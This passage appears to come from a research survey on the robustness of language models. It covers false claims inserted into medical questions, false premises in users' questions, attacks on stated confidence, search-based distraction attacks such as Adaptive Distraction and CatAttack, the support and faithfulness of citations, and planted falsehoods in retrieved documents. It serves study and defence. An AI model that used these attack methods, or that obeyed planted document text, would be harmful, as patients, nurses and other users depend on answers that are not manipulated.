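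The program matched claims to questions by their wording, not by whether they would mislead a model. For example, it paired a claim about intensive care with a question about survival after lung cancer surgery. An attacker would choose a claim that supports a particular wrong answer. In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) did this for 10,932 medical questions, using a language model to write a false sentence supporting each wrong option. They tested eleven model configurations, all but one from early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

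Adding one such sentence cut average accuracy from 71.1 to 38.0 percent. About half (51.5 percent) of the answers that had been right became wrong, and most of these switched to the option that the sentence supported, which random variation wouldn't explain. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest clean accuracy, 83.5 percent, but fell to 29.9 percent. When every option came with a supporting sentence, including a true one for the right answer, average accuracy was almost unchanged at 70.5 percent, but 18.7 percent of the answers that had been right still became wrong.

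Some of these changes may have been reasonable. A panel of clinicians, clinical students and researchers reviewed a sample of the questions and judged that the original answer was still right in 84.3 percent of them. The remaining 16 percent can't account for most of the 51.5 percent failure rate, but they probably inflate it. The false sentence was also part of the question, and people taking exams normally trust the information they are given. Warning the models that added context might be false reduced the failure rate by 10 to 14 percentage points in three configurations, so misplaced trust explains some of the failures, but far from all.

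More reasoning had mixed effects. It lowered the share of right answers lost from 39.6 to 36.1 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 42.6 to 39.9 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It raised the share from 61.7 to 65.0 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 37.5 to 54.0 percent for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, even though Flash-Lite's clean accuracy improved.

A false sentence can mislead a model without giving an argument. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, compared invented evidence for a wrong option with a bare assertion that the option was correct, using 8,627 of the same questions. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 21 percent of the time after the invented evidence and 49 percent of the time after the assertion. Two open models showed the same pattern. On a subset of the questions, 87 percent of GPT-5.4's visible replies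 did not mention the assertion, so a reader would often not know it was there.

### Mistaken users and attackers

The question of which university Tesla attended after he moved to Chicago could come from a student who misread a biography or from someone trying to make a homework assistant produce false history. Which of the two sent it can't be determined from the message alone.

When a model can check a claim against what it knows, correcting the mistake is the best response to the student and also defeats the attacker. Refusing to answer would stop the attack too, but it would leave the student with the false belief.

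When only the user could know whether a claim is true, the message alone doesn't show whether the user is being honest. If someone writes that they are allergic to penicillin, a medical assistant should normally believe them and suggest another drug. But someone who simply wants a different antibiotic could write the same sentence. Believing every such claim lets people choose their treatment by lying, while doubting every claim endangers those who really are allergic. The assistant needs either information from outside the message, such as a medical record, or a rule for what it may do on a user's word alone.

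Current models are much more likely to be swayed by a false claim when it appears to come from an authority than when it appears to come from a patient. In MedMisBench, false claims overturned 69.5 percent of right answers when presented as coming from an authority, such as a guideline, and 18.5 percent when presented as a patient's belief. Linzmayer and Elhadad found that a bare assertion increased GPT-5.4's choice of the wrong option by 71 points when attributed to an authority, 53 with no attribution and only 4 when attributed to a patient. Resisting patients' claims is useful when they are wrong about medicine, but a model that simply distrusted patients would get the same result, and patients are often right about their own symptoms. An attacker could also get around this resistance by presenting the claim as a guideline.

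Many failures come from users' honest mistakes rather than from attacks. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots with web search in February 2026 on questions about the day's BBC News stories, then changed facts in the questions in ways that real users might misremember. Chatbots that had answered 88 to 96 percent of the well-formed questions correctly answered 19 to 70 percent of the altered ones correctly. The most vulnerable chatbot accepted the false premise 64 percent of the time.

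Noticing a false premise in a question and answering correctly were partly separate skills. The chatbot that caught the most false premises (80 percent) came second in accuracy. The most accurate chatbot caught only 59 percent but was better at finding the right story. A count of correct answers therefore doesn't show whether a chatbot told the user about the false premise.

### Attacks on stated confidence

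Some systems ask a model to state its confidence in an answer, for example "B, 80%", and send low-confidence answers to a person for review. These figures can be unreliable even without an attack. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that all ten of the smaller open models in its main analysis stated confidence well above their accuracy on MMLU-Pro.

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, searched for small edits that would lower the confidence a model states. One method measures how much removing each word changes that confidence, then replaces the most influential words with synonyms. This method needs no access to the model's internals, because the confidence that guides the search appears in the model's reply. A simpler method tries random synonyms, swaps of neighbouring words and deletions.

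They ran both methods on Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, using three sets of questions and four ways of asking for confidence. Averaged over these 24 combinations:

| Attack | Questions with lower confidence | Fall in average confidence | Right answers that changed | Wrong answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted synonyms | 29.3% | 5.8 points | 22.2% | 34.9% |
| Random edits | 42.5% | 7.6 points | 42.0% | 74.0% |

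Obadinma and Zhu also report that up to 100 percent of originally right answers changed under the most extreme combinations. The random edits include deleting words, so some of the changed answers may be justified. Wrong answers changed more often than right ones, as Dutta and colleagues found for compressed models.

Lower confidence is sometimes an improvement. If a model states 90 percent confidence but is right 70 percent of the time, an edit that reduces the figure to 75 brings it closer to the model's actual accuracy. The problem is that the edit changes the figure for reasons unrelated to the question. An attacker could lower confidence to overload the people who review uncertain answers. Getting a wrong answer past them would require raising confidence, which these attacks did not try to do. Most of the defences that Obadinma and Zhu tried were ineffective or made matters worse. All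 the models they tested are now old, so the results are better evidence that the method works than of how current models would do.

### Distractions found by search

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Distraction*, used the model under attack to guide a search for irrelevant context. An earlier version of the paper, *Breaking Focus* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), gives the procedure in detail. A second model adds context to a multiple-choice question, writing one version to favour each wrong option. The attacked model answers each version several times, and the program gives the version a priority of

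V = exp(α/r) / depth^γ

where r is the share of right answers, depth is the number of rounds of additions, and the experiments set α = 2 and γ = 1. A version that still gets half its answers right after one round scores e⁴, or about 55. One that gets a quarter right after two rounds scores e⁸/2, or about 1,490, so the program expands that one first. A version succeeds when r reaches 0. The program discards versions that grow too long or that a model judges to have changed the meaning.

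The next table compares accuracy, in percent, under this search and two simpler changes. One lengthens the question without changing its meaning, and the other has a model write a distraction in a single attempt.

| Model | Clean | Longer question | Single attempt | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.0 | 72.7 | 76.0 | 18.5 |
| o1-mini | 86.0 | 69.4 | 77.0 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | 94.0 | 81.8 | 85.0 | 39.0 |
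| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.9 | 83.8 | 82.0 | 49.5 |
| Average of seven models | 84.3 | 75.7 | 77.4 | 32.3 |

A single distraction lowered scores by 7 points on average, while one found by searching lowered them by 52. The 32.3 percent isn't an estimate for a whole exam because the method filters out questions that look hard to disrupt. In a separate test, this filter raised the success rate against GPT-4o from 53 to 72 percent. Some of the added context may also have changed which answer was best. In the full results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 53 points on common-sense questions but 23 on MMLU. Extra details may change the most plausible answer to an everyday question more easily than the answer to an exam question, which could explain the gap, but so could other differences between the tests.

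Instructions to focus on the essential information changed accuracy by less than 3 points. Training on examples of right and wrong answers to the altered questions worked better, raising Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy on such questions from 19.5 to 68.0 percent. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* that training with strong distractors also helps on kinds of problems outside the training data.

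This search needs many answers from the attacked model for each question. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for irrelevant sentences that would make a model fail on any maths problem, and searched on a cheaper model than their target. In their method, CatAttack, GPT-4o revised each problem until DeepSeek V3 got it wrong, up to a limit of 20 revisions. This succeeded on 574 of 1,618 problems, and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 also appeared to fail on 114 of those. Human reviewers found that only 60 percent of the altered problems had kept their meaning, and that R1 was actually wrong on about 80 percent of those. At these rates, about 55 of the 114 were real failures.

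From these, Rajeev and colleagues picked three sentences that can be added to any problem: general financial advice, a fact about animals, and a question hinting at a wrong number. On 225 new problems, R1's error rate was 1.5 percent without them and 4.5 percent when a problem counted as an error if R1 failed it with any of the three. That comparison probably exaggerates their effect. If 1.5 percent is the chance of an error in a single run, three independent runs with no added sentence would produce at least one error 4.4 percent of the time. Taken separately, the three sentences multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7, 1.0 and 2.0.

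The sentences also made answers longer. R1's reply was more than twice its original length for 16 percent of the altered problems, and o1's was for 10 percent. An attacker could therefore raise a company's costs without causing any wrong answers.

Later results suggest that reasoning helps against irrelevant text but doesn't always solve the problem. In *DAGGER* (2026), which added distracting details to maths problems in Bangla, reasoning models still lost 14 to 20 points, while ordinary models with chain-of-thought prompting lost up to 41. Larger and newer models did much better when the added text was meaningless words. Zhang and colleagues found that, at high reasoning effort, such words changed the average MMLU-Pro accuracy of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 by half a point or less and lengthened their reasoning by at most about 10 percent. Neither study searched for the most damaging text, so the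 results don't show how these models would do against an attack like Adaptive Distraction.

### How much the worst case matters

Critics can fairly object that worst-case tests exaggerate everyday risk. Few people write questions by tree search, and a wording that fails once in 100,000 messages hardly affects ordinary users. If a share h of messages is hostile, the overall error rate is

(1 − h) × ordinary error + h × error under attack

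If a chatbot gets 5 percent of ordinary messages wrong and 60 percent of hostile ones, and 1 percent of all messages are hostile, its overall error rate is 5.55 percent. Hostile messages this rare have little effect on an estimate of how often the chatbot is wrong.

Attackers, however, choose both the wording and when to use it. Suppose a customer finds a wording that gets an airline's AI agent to approve invalid refund claims. That customer can use it on the most expensive tickets and share it with others, so a rare wording can become common. The damage then depends on how much each approval costs and how quickly the airline notices, and the 5.55 percent figure measures neither. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes earlier research in which the most harmful of several equivalent prompts was often unpredictable, so the airline can't count on finding the wording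 first.

The right score therefore depends on who can write the input and what they could gain from an error. Average accuracy on realistic questions suits a tool that only hospital staff use, provided the questions include the mistakes staff make. The refund agent also needs a robust accuracy score, measured with as many attempts as a customer would get. If its failures are scattered across wordings, limiting how often a customer can repeat a claim would block many attacks, but it wouldn't help against a sentence that someone had already tested on another model.

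## What it means for a source to support an answer

Experimenters can count an attacker's successes because they know the right answers. People who ask a model questions usually don't, so many systems give them citations to check. A citation helps only if the source alone is enough to support the claim. Even then, the source may be wrong, or the model may not have used it.

### Support, truth, reliability and use

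A simple test is to put "according to the citation" in front of the claim and ask whether the result is accurate. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) suggest this test in the instructions for their model judge in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*. The judge needs a complete claim to apply the test, but a citation may be attached to a single word. Wallat and colleagues give the example of an answer about penguins, where a citation attached to the word "tallest" concerns the claim that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world.

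A true claim can have an irrelevant citation, as when the answer "Prague" cites sentence 2 of the Tesla passage, which names no city. Real cases can be harder to spot. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) describes an answer in which GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen. The study GPT-4o cited used that dose but did not test which dose was safest.

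A source can fully support a false claim. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) altered the dates in retrieved passages, and Qwen2.5-7B then answered that the first iPhone came out on June 29, 1967. The passages it cited contained that year, and the model evidently took it from them.

A source can also support only part of a claim. One example is the claim that two of Tesla's uncles paid for his move to Prague the year after his father died. Sentence 1 of the Tesla passage supports the part about the payment but not the part about the death. Other claims need two sources together. To confirm that Tesla was 23 when he left for Prague, a reader needs the date of the move from one source and his date of birth, in July 1856, from another. A judge who reads the sources one at a time will wrongly reject the claim, because neither supports it alone.

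### Citation precision and recall

**Citation precision** is the share of citations that support the sentences they are attached to. **Citation recall** is the share of sentences that have a supporting citation. Thakur and colleagues give full support a weight of 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. Suppose a system writes four sentences about Tesla, using the two sentences of the passage as its sources:

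| Sentence in the answer | Source cited | Support | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla moved to Prague in 1880. | 1 | Full | 1 |
| Two of his uncles paid, his father having died the year before. | 1 | Partial | 0.5 |
| He attended lectures as an auditor. | 1 | None | 0 |
| He left the city in 1881. | None | None | 0 |

precision = (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.5

recall = (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.375

All four sentences are true, so neither score measures accuracy. If the system cited source 2 for the lectures, precision would rise to 0.83 and recall to 0.63. If it deleted its existing citation for the lectures instead, precision would still rise, to 0.75, but recall would stay at 0.375. A system can therefore improve its precision by citing less, which is why studies usually report both measures.

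The scores also depend on the scoring rules. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, accepts a citation if it supports some key points of the sentence. Under this rule, the second sentence would get full credit, and precision would be 0.67. *DEEPRUBRIC* also asks a judge whether each uncited sentence needs a citation, so a linking phrase doesn't lower recall. Thakur and colleagues count every uncited sentence as unsupported. To save money, they also judged only the first source cited for each sentence, so the claim about Tesla's age could not have earned full support.

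### How automatic judges score support

Checking every source by hand takes a long time, so most studies use a program. An entailment model estimates the probability that a claim follows from a source. It is trained on pairs of texts that people have labelled. A general language model can do the same job with written instructions. In both cases, the result depends on how much evidence the model requires before it accepts a citation.

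In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five automatic judges on the same answers from scientific research agents. Each judge rejected between about 3 and 18 percent of the citations. On 208 claims with human labels, the most lenient judge accepted 90 percent of the supported claims and rejected 54 percent of the unsupported ones. The strictest accepted 25 percent and rejected 97 percent. Both were about equally good at ranking supported claims above unsupported ones, so they differ mainly in their threshold for accepting a claim.

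These error rates can't be used to correct the agents' scores. A judge that rejects 75 percent of good citations and 97 percent of bad ones would reject at least 75 percent of any set of citations, far more than 18 percent. The strict judge's error rates must therefore have been different on the agents' answers than on the labelled claims.

Model judges are often more lenient than people. Thakur and colleagues had GPT-4o and human assessors give 6,742 pairs of sentences and sources one of three possible grades, and the grades matched 56 percent of the time. The assessors found no support in 35 percent of the pairs, compared with 18 percent for GPT-4o. Other assessors saw GPT-4o's grade before giving their own and matched it 72 percent of the time, perhaps partly because it swayed them. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers and a model judge agreed on whether a claim had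 full support 69 percent of the time, and the model was more lenient in 85 percent of the disagreements. Some newer judges are stricter. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that a human annotator had accepted, apparently because it labeled claims as overstated more readily.

A disagreement between a model judge and a human assessor doesn't show that the model is wrong. Thakur and colleagues had another person rejudge 537 of their pairs, and this person agreed more with GPT-4o than with the original assessors, though not strongly with either. Short evidence probably makes the task easier. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tests models that back clinical claims with word-for-word quotes, two annotators each agreed with the model judge on about 90 percent of 70 pairs.

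### Support in research agents, chatbots and medical answers

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents that search the web and write reports with citations. A program fetched each cited page, and a model judge compared it with the claim. For the eleven commercial models, all since superseded, at least 94 percent of the links worked and at least 80 percent of the pages were on topic. The pages supported far fewer of the claims, from 39 percent for GPT-5 Mini to 77 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. Support also fell as agents searched more. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

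The method may understate support. The program applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, even if it was intended only for the last one. The judge also counted uncertain cases as failures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an earlier test with much higher scores, 78 percent for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94 percent for Claude with search. It also reports that 3 to 13 percent of cited web addresses are fabricated, so a support score that leaves out pages that can't be opened will be too high.

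Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They also sent 1,000 of the users' prompts directly to the companies' models. The citation right after a claim supported it 30 to 46 percent of the time. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, pages that the search returned but the answer never cited supported another 14 to 53 percent of claims. At least 15 to 20 percent of claims had no support in any page the search found.

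Amani and colleagues found that uncited pages support some claims. They conclude that those claims rely on the pages, but a model could have learned the same facts in training. In ChatGPT's answers, a model judge gave unsupported claims an average factuality score of 2.84 out of 5, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the adjacent citation. Missing support was therefore a warning sign, but it didn't prove that a claim was wrong.

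Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when 18 medical experts assessed the answers that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, both now old, gave to 200 questions with and without retrieval. Of the retrieved passages that the models cited, 41 percent were relevant for GPT-4o and 43 percent for Llama. GPT-4o's statements were factual 97.1 percent of the time when they cited a relevant passage and 95.2 percent when they cited an irrelevant one. For Llama, the figures were 94.0 and 85.3 percent, so its error rate was more than twice as high when the cited passage was irrelevant.

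Irrelevant passages may have misled the models, but hard questions could also explain the pattern. Search finds less on obscure subjects, and models also make more mistakes on them. For 31 percent of the questions, none of the 16 best-matching passages was relevant. Kim and colleagues counted a passage as relevant if it contained something a good answer needed, which isn't quite the same as supporting the sentence that cites it.

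### Testing whether the model used the source

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the source supports the claim and had a causal effect on it. Researchers test for that effect by changing the documents and running the model again.

The simplest change is to remove a source and see whether the answer or its citations change, as *ProvenAI* (2026) does. This can miss a source that the model used. If two documents contain the date of Tesla's move, the model can still take it from the second after the first is removed.

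Wallat and colleagues tested whether Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to answer from documents with citations, cites the documents it uses. The model answered real search questions from five documents each. The researchers then took a short phrase from an answer, usually two to four tokens, added it to a document the model had not cited for that phrase, and asked again. A model that cites the documents it uses should ignore the addition. Command R+ cited the altered document 12 percent of the time when it was a random document, 55 percent when the model had already cited it for something else, and 57 percent when it was relevant but had not been cited at all. The last figure is the source of the widely quoted finding that up to 57 percent of citations lack faithfulness.

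### The controlled reproduction

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article was still there.

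They added a control, which was to run the same documents without the planted words. The effect of planting is then

effect = P(cites the document | words planted) − P(cites the document | no words planted)

For relevant but uncited documents, the second term is zero by design, because removing the planted words restores the original prompt, and the original answer did not cite that document for that claim. For documents from unrelated questions, the control rate was 0.2 percent.

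The control matters most for documents that the answer already cites for another sentence. Khan and Bhuyan picked such documents, so when any citation of the document counted, the citation rate was 100 percent without planting and 79 to 90 percent after it. Without the control, the rate after planting would look like very frequent unfaithfulness. When they counted only citations attached to the original claim, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 points.

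They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model. The training rewarded correct final answers, and for R-Search also rewarded search steps, but it did not reward accurate citations. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model moved its citation to a relevant document it had not cited before.

| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
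|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

None of the agents was clearly better than the base model. The only statistically significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search was 3 points worse. The study was large enough to detect a change of about 7 points, so it could have missed a small improvement. Khan and Bhuyan also gave every model the same five passages and turned off the agents' own searching, so the agents might cite differently in normal use.

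The control rate is zero in the condition that produced the 57 percent figure, so the control does not reduce that figure. However, Wallat and colleagues calculated their rates only from the 63 to 70 percent of new answers in which they could find the original phrase again. If the model never cited the planted document for that phrase in the other answers, the rate across all answers would be 36 to 40 percent. Khan and Bhuyan kept every answer and got 14 percent on the same kind of question, but they also used a different model, prompt and way of choosing the words, so the gap has several possible causes.

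Planting is also designed to tempt the model, so it shows how easily a citation can be moved but doesn't measure how many citations in ordinary answers are unfaithful. In the Joker case, the model may have used the Ledger article the first time. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model citing the altered passage may be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the words are now there. That explanation is less convincing for a fragment like "Heath Ledger plays the", which establishes nothing about the film. The 57 percent is best read as the rate at which one 2024 model followed planted words in the most tempting condition.

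### Changing a fact instead of adding one

Abbas and colleagues tested more directly whether an answer came from the retrieved passages. They found a number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages and asked the question again. A model that repeats the old number has relied on memory rather than the passages. When they changed the founding date of the Seljuk Empire from 1037 to 1866, Qwen2.5-7B still answered 1037 and cited two of the altered passages.

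Among six open models, the share of clear cases answered from memory ranged from 1.2 percent for the smallest to 15.7 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. The four larger models attached a citation to 89 to 100 percent of these answers, about the same share as for answers from the passages. The rates depend on the method. An earlier version of the test left the old number in the passages' titles, where models could read it, which roughly doubled the measured rates. For Qwen2.5-7B, moving dates by 2 to 5 years gave a rate of 4.6 percent, while moving them by 120 to 200 years gave 16.3 percent. The smaller change gives the better estimate, because it is reasonable for a model to reject an absurd date.

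Entailment models did no better than chance at telling the two kinds of answer apart. Abbas and colleagues argue that this happens because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it wrote. When the documents are unaltered, that would make the two kinds indistinguishable to any support judge. In this experiment, however, the cited passages no longer contained the number in the answer, so the entailment models also failed to detect missing support, which is the task they are designed for.

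### What triggers a citation inside a model

Changing a document shows whether it affects the output but not how the model decides to cite it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* looked for that mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B. The model answered simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an unrelated one. The experimenters then copied internal activations from one run into the other, one location at a time. They measured how far each copy shifted the model's preference between opening a citation and ending the sentence:

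score = (patched − unrelated) / (relevant − unrelated)

Each term is the model's score for the bracket that opens a citation minus its score for a full stop. A result of 1 means the copied activations fully restored the citation, and 0 means they had no effect.

Activations at the word "Uganda" in the question had a strong effect, even though the question was the same in both runs. They seem to carry information about whether the same name appears in the document. Activations at the answer were not among the most influential. The paper concludes that whether the model cites depends largely on matching names, in a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer. In a further test, strengthening the components involved by 20 percent restored over 90 percent of missing citations and barely changed the accuracy of the answers, as expected if the two processes are partly separate.

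Name matching could also explain why a few planted words attract a citation. But the experimenters did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they have not shown that it ignored the documents. They studied one small model, mostly on questions that each asked about a single fact.

### Whether faithfulness matters once there is support

One can argue that faithfulness adds nothing for a reader who has checked the source. A historian who remembers a date and then looks up a reference for it hasn't misled anyone, because the reference still establishes the date. Likewise, if sentence 1 shows that Tesla went to Prague, it does so whether the model read the sentence or recalled the fact from training. A faithful answer can also be false, as in the 1967 iPhone example.

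Wallat and colleagues reply that support can be hard to check in fields with complex documents, such as law and medicine. Readers who can't check each claim may take the citations as a sign that the answer came from the documents, which is wrong if the citations are unfaithful. A model that settles on an answer first may also cite the one study that agrees with it and leave out three that don't. The citation would pass a support check but mislead the reader about the overall evidence.

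Faithfulness matters most when the documents change. Suppose a hospital lowers a recommended dose in its guideline. A system that uses the guideline will give the new dose, while one that answers from memory may give the old dose and cite the new guideline. Checking support before the revision would not reveal this difference, because both systems would have given the right dose and cited a guideline that supported it. For 220 claims in the experiment by Abbas and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any documents. It followed the altered passages on 191 of these claims and kept the old number on the other 29.

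Support is therefore enough for someone checking a single claim against a source they trust. The hospital also needs to know whether its system will follow the next revision of the guideline, and it can find out by changing doses in a test copy and asking the same questions again.

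## Support when the documents are noisy, conflicting or false

A system that passes the hospital's test by following the altered guideline would probably also follow a wrong dose that someone inserted into the real guideline. Retrieval moves the weak point from the model's memory, which stays fixed after training, to documents that can change daily and that outsiders may be able to edit.

Retrieval is usually worth this risk, though the benefit depends on what the passages contain. In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on 200 questions that need facts from more than one article. The model got 58 percent right with five retrieved passages and 22 percent from memory alone.

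### What can be wrong with a document

Suppose a nurse asks for the daily dose of a drug. The model learned in training that it is 10 mg, and the hospital has since lowered it to 5 mg. Search could return four kinds of unhelpful document:

- **Irrelevant:** a page about a drug with a similar name. A good answer ignores it and, if the search found nothing else, reports that the documents don't give the dose.
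- **Outdated:** last year's guideline, which gives 10 mg. A good answer uses the current version and mentions the change.
- **Contradictory:** a current leaflet that gives 10 mg where the guideline gives 5 mg. A good answer reports both figures and their sources, unless there is a reason to prefer one.
- **Planted:** a copy of the guideline that someone has altered to read 50 mg. A good answer doesn't repeat the figure, and ideally warns the nurse about it.

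These labels describe where a document came from, which its text may not reveal. An altered guideline can look just like a revised one.

### Losing the right passage

Jain and Vedam measured what happens when one passage changes. They usually picked a passage that the model had reported using and that contained a needed fact. They removed it, replaced it with one that didn't support the answer, or added a second copy. They then compared the model's answer, its stated confidence and the passages it reported using.

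In the table, the evidence score is the percentage of reported passages that came from the articles needed for the answer. Confidence error is the gap between stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and the result, scored 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. GPT-5.2, since superseded, answered 100 of the questions.

| Change | Qwen3-8B: right | Evidence score | Confidence error | GPT-5.2: right | Evidence score | Confidence error |
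|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 82.3 | 0.42 | 69.0% | 87.8 | 0.31 |
| Removed | 28.5% | 39.2 | 0.64 | 48.0% | 57.5 | 0.41 |
| Replaced | 27.0% | 35.3 | 0.67 | 49.0% | 53.3 | 0.42 |
| Copied | 58.5% | 84.5 | 0.42 | 67.0% | 88.0 | 0.34 |

Replacing a passage with irrelevant text did about as much harm as removing it, so most of the damage came from losing the evidence. The replacements weren't false, so this result doesn't show how the models would handle a false passage.

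The models also failed to lower their confidence enough when the evidence was gone, and confidence error rose. In one case, about an illustrator born in 1962, replacing a passage changed the answer from 1970 to 1968 and raised the confidence from 0.5 to 0.9. Qwen3-8B handled missing evidence well when asked for the population of the county that contains Brown State Fishing Lake. It answered 9,984 with a confidence of 0.9 when it had the right passage, and "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 when it did not. The accuracy score counts "Unknown" as an error, but confidence error would have fallen if the models had usually responded this way.

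To capture such changes, Jain and Vedam combine three differences between the runs into one number:

D = 0.5 J + 0.3 A + 0.2 |c − c′|

J is the share of passages used in only one run, out of all the passages used in either. A is 1 if the answer changed and 0 if it didn't, and c and c′ are the two confidence levels. If a model first uses passages 1 and 2 and then passages 1 and 3, J is 2/3, so D is 0.33 even if the answer and confidence stay the same. For Qwen3-8B, D averaged 0.07 after copying and 0.63 after removal. Part of the removal figure is automatic, because a model can't report using a passage that is no longer there. J also relies on the model's report of which passages it used, and those may not be the ones that influenced the answer.

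Removing one passage at a time can understate how much an answer depends on the documents. On 51 questions for which the search had found two needed passages, removing one lowered Qwen3-8B's F1 score by about 20 points, and removing both lowered it by 49. On seven of these questions, the model succeeded when either passage was removed alone but failed when both were removed.

### Following the documents or trusting memory

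A model that always follows its documents will repeat planted falsehoods, while one that always trusts its memory will ignore corrections. Consider two cases in which the model remembers a dose of 10 mg and the guideline says 5 mg:

- **Case A:** the hospital has lowered the dose to 5 mg.
- **Case B:** the dose is still 10 mg, and an intruder has changed the file to 5 mg.

Suppose a model gets the same prompt in two cases. In case A, the document is right and the model's memory is wrong, and in case B the reverse is true. A model that follows the document with probability q, and its memory otherwise, is right with probability q in A and 1 − q in B, so any gain in one case is an equal loss in the other. Better reasoning about the text can't help, because the text is the same. Reporting the conflict avoids a false statement in both cases, but a nurse asking for a dose still wouldn't get one.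 The model can tell the cases apart only if it has information about the source, such as a record of who changed the file.

A simple formula shows how much source reliability matters. Take a yes-or-no question on which memory and the document disagree, so that exactly one of them is right. If the document is right with probability d and memory with probability m, and their errors are independent, then

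P(document right | they disagree) = d(1 − m) / [d(1 − m) + m(1 − d)]

Suppose a model that is right 90 percent of the time disagrees with a document, and one of them is correct. The document has an 84 percent chance of being the correct one if its source is right 98 percent of the time, but only a 14 percent chance if its source is right 60 percent of the time. The document is the better choice whenever its source is right more often than the model. An attacker can defeat this calculation by planting a falsehood on a site with a good record.

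Xu, Liu and Shi (2026), in *TrustMargin*, report that when a model's answers with and without retrieval differ, each is better in some cases. Their method chooses between the two using the probabilities the model assigns. This can account for how strongly the model remembers a fact, but it can't distinguish case A from case B, where those probabilities would be the same.

Models respond to information about sources. In an example from *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026), a model's answer depended on whether a conflicting claim was labeled high-authority or low-authority. Labels help only if they are accurate, and false claims in medical questions did far more damage when they appeared to come from an authority.

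Whether a model should follow a document can also depend on the task. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) argues that studies of conflicts between a document and what the model learned in training contradict each other because they compare different situations. A model should follow a page, even when it is wrong, if the user asks what the page states, but it may need to reject the page's claims if the user asks what is true.

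Already knowing the correct answer gives a model some protection against false documents. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) gave six models conflicting evidence in two languages and found that accuracy was lowest when a model's own knowledge was wrong in both languages. False documents are therefore most dangerous on subjects the model knows little about, which are also the subjects where retrieval is most useful.

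### Health questions with true and false documents

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025), Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues tested this conflict on 49 questions about whether a treatment works, such as whether duct tape cures warts. Of these, 22 were about COVID-19 and 27 were about other conditions. Human assessors had already labelled real web pages on each question as helpful or harmful, based mainly on whether the pages agreed with the medical evidence. The researchers added six sets of adversarial documents, which language models had written to promote the wrong answer.

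The six models tested have all since been superseded. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, classified which side each reply took, and its labels closely matched GPT-4o-mini's. The table shows the percentage of neutrally worded questions that models answered correctly when given one document at a time. It includes three of the six adversarial sets.

| Document | GPT-4.1, general health | GPT-5, general health | GPT-4.1, COVID-19 | GPT-5, COVID-19 |
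|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 81.6 | 86.3 | 86.3 |
| Helpful page | 98.2 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 94.8 |
| Harmful page | 37.7 | 43.4 | 70.3 | 80.2 |
| Harmful page, rewritten by a model | 60.7 | 55.9 | 86.0 | 90.7 |
| Helpful page with its facts reversed | 34.5 | 37.1 | 78.8 | 82.9 |
| Most damaging adversarial set | 4.4 | 2.6 | 19.2 | 31.1 |

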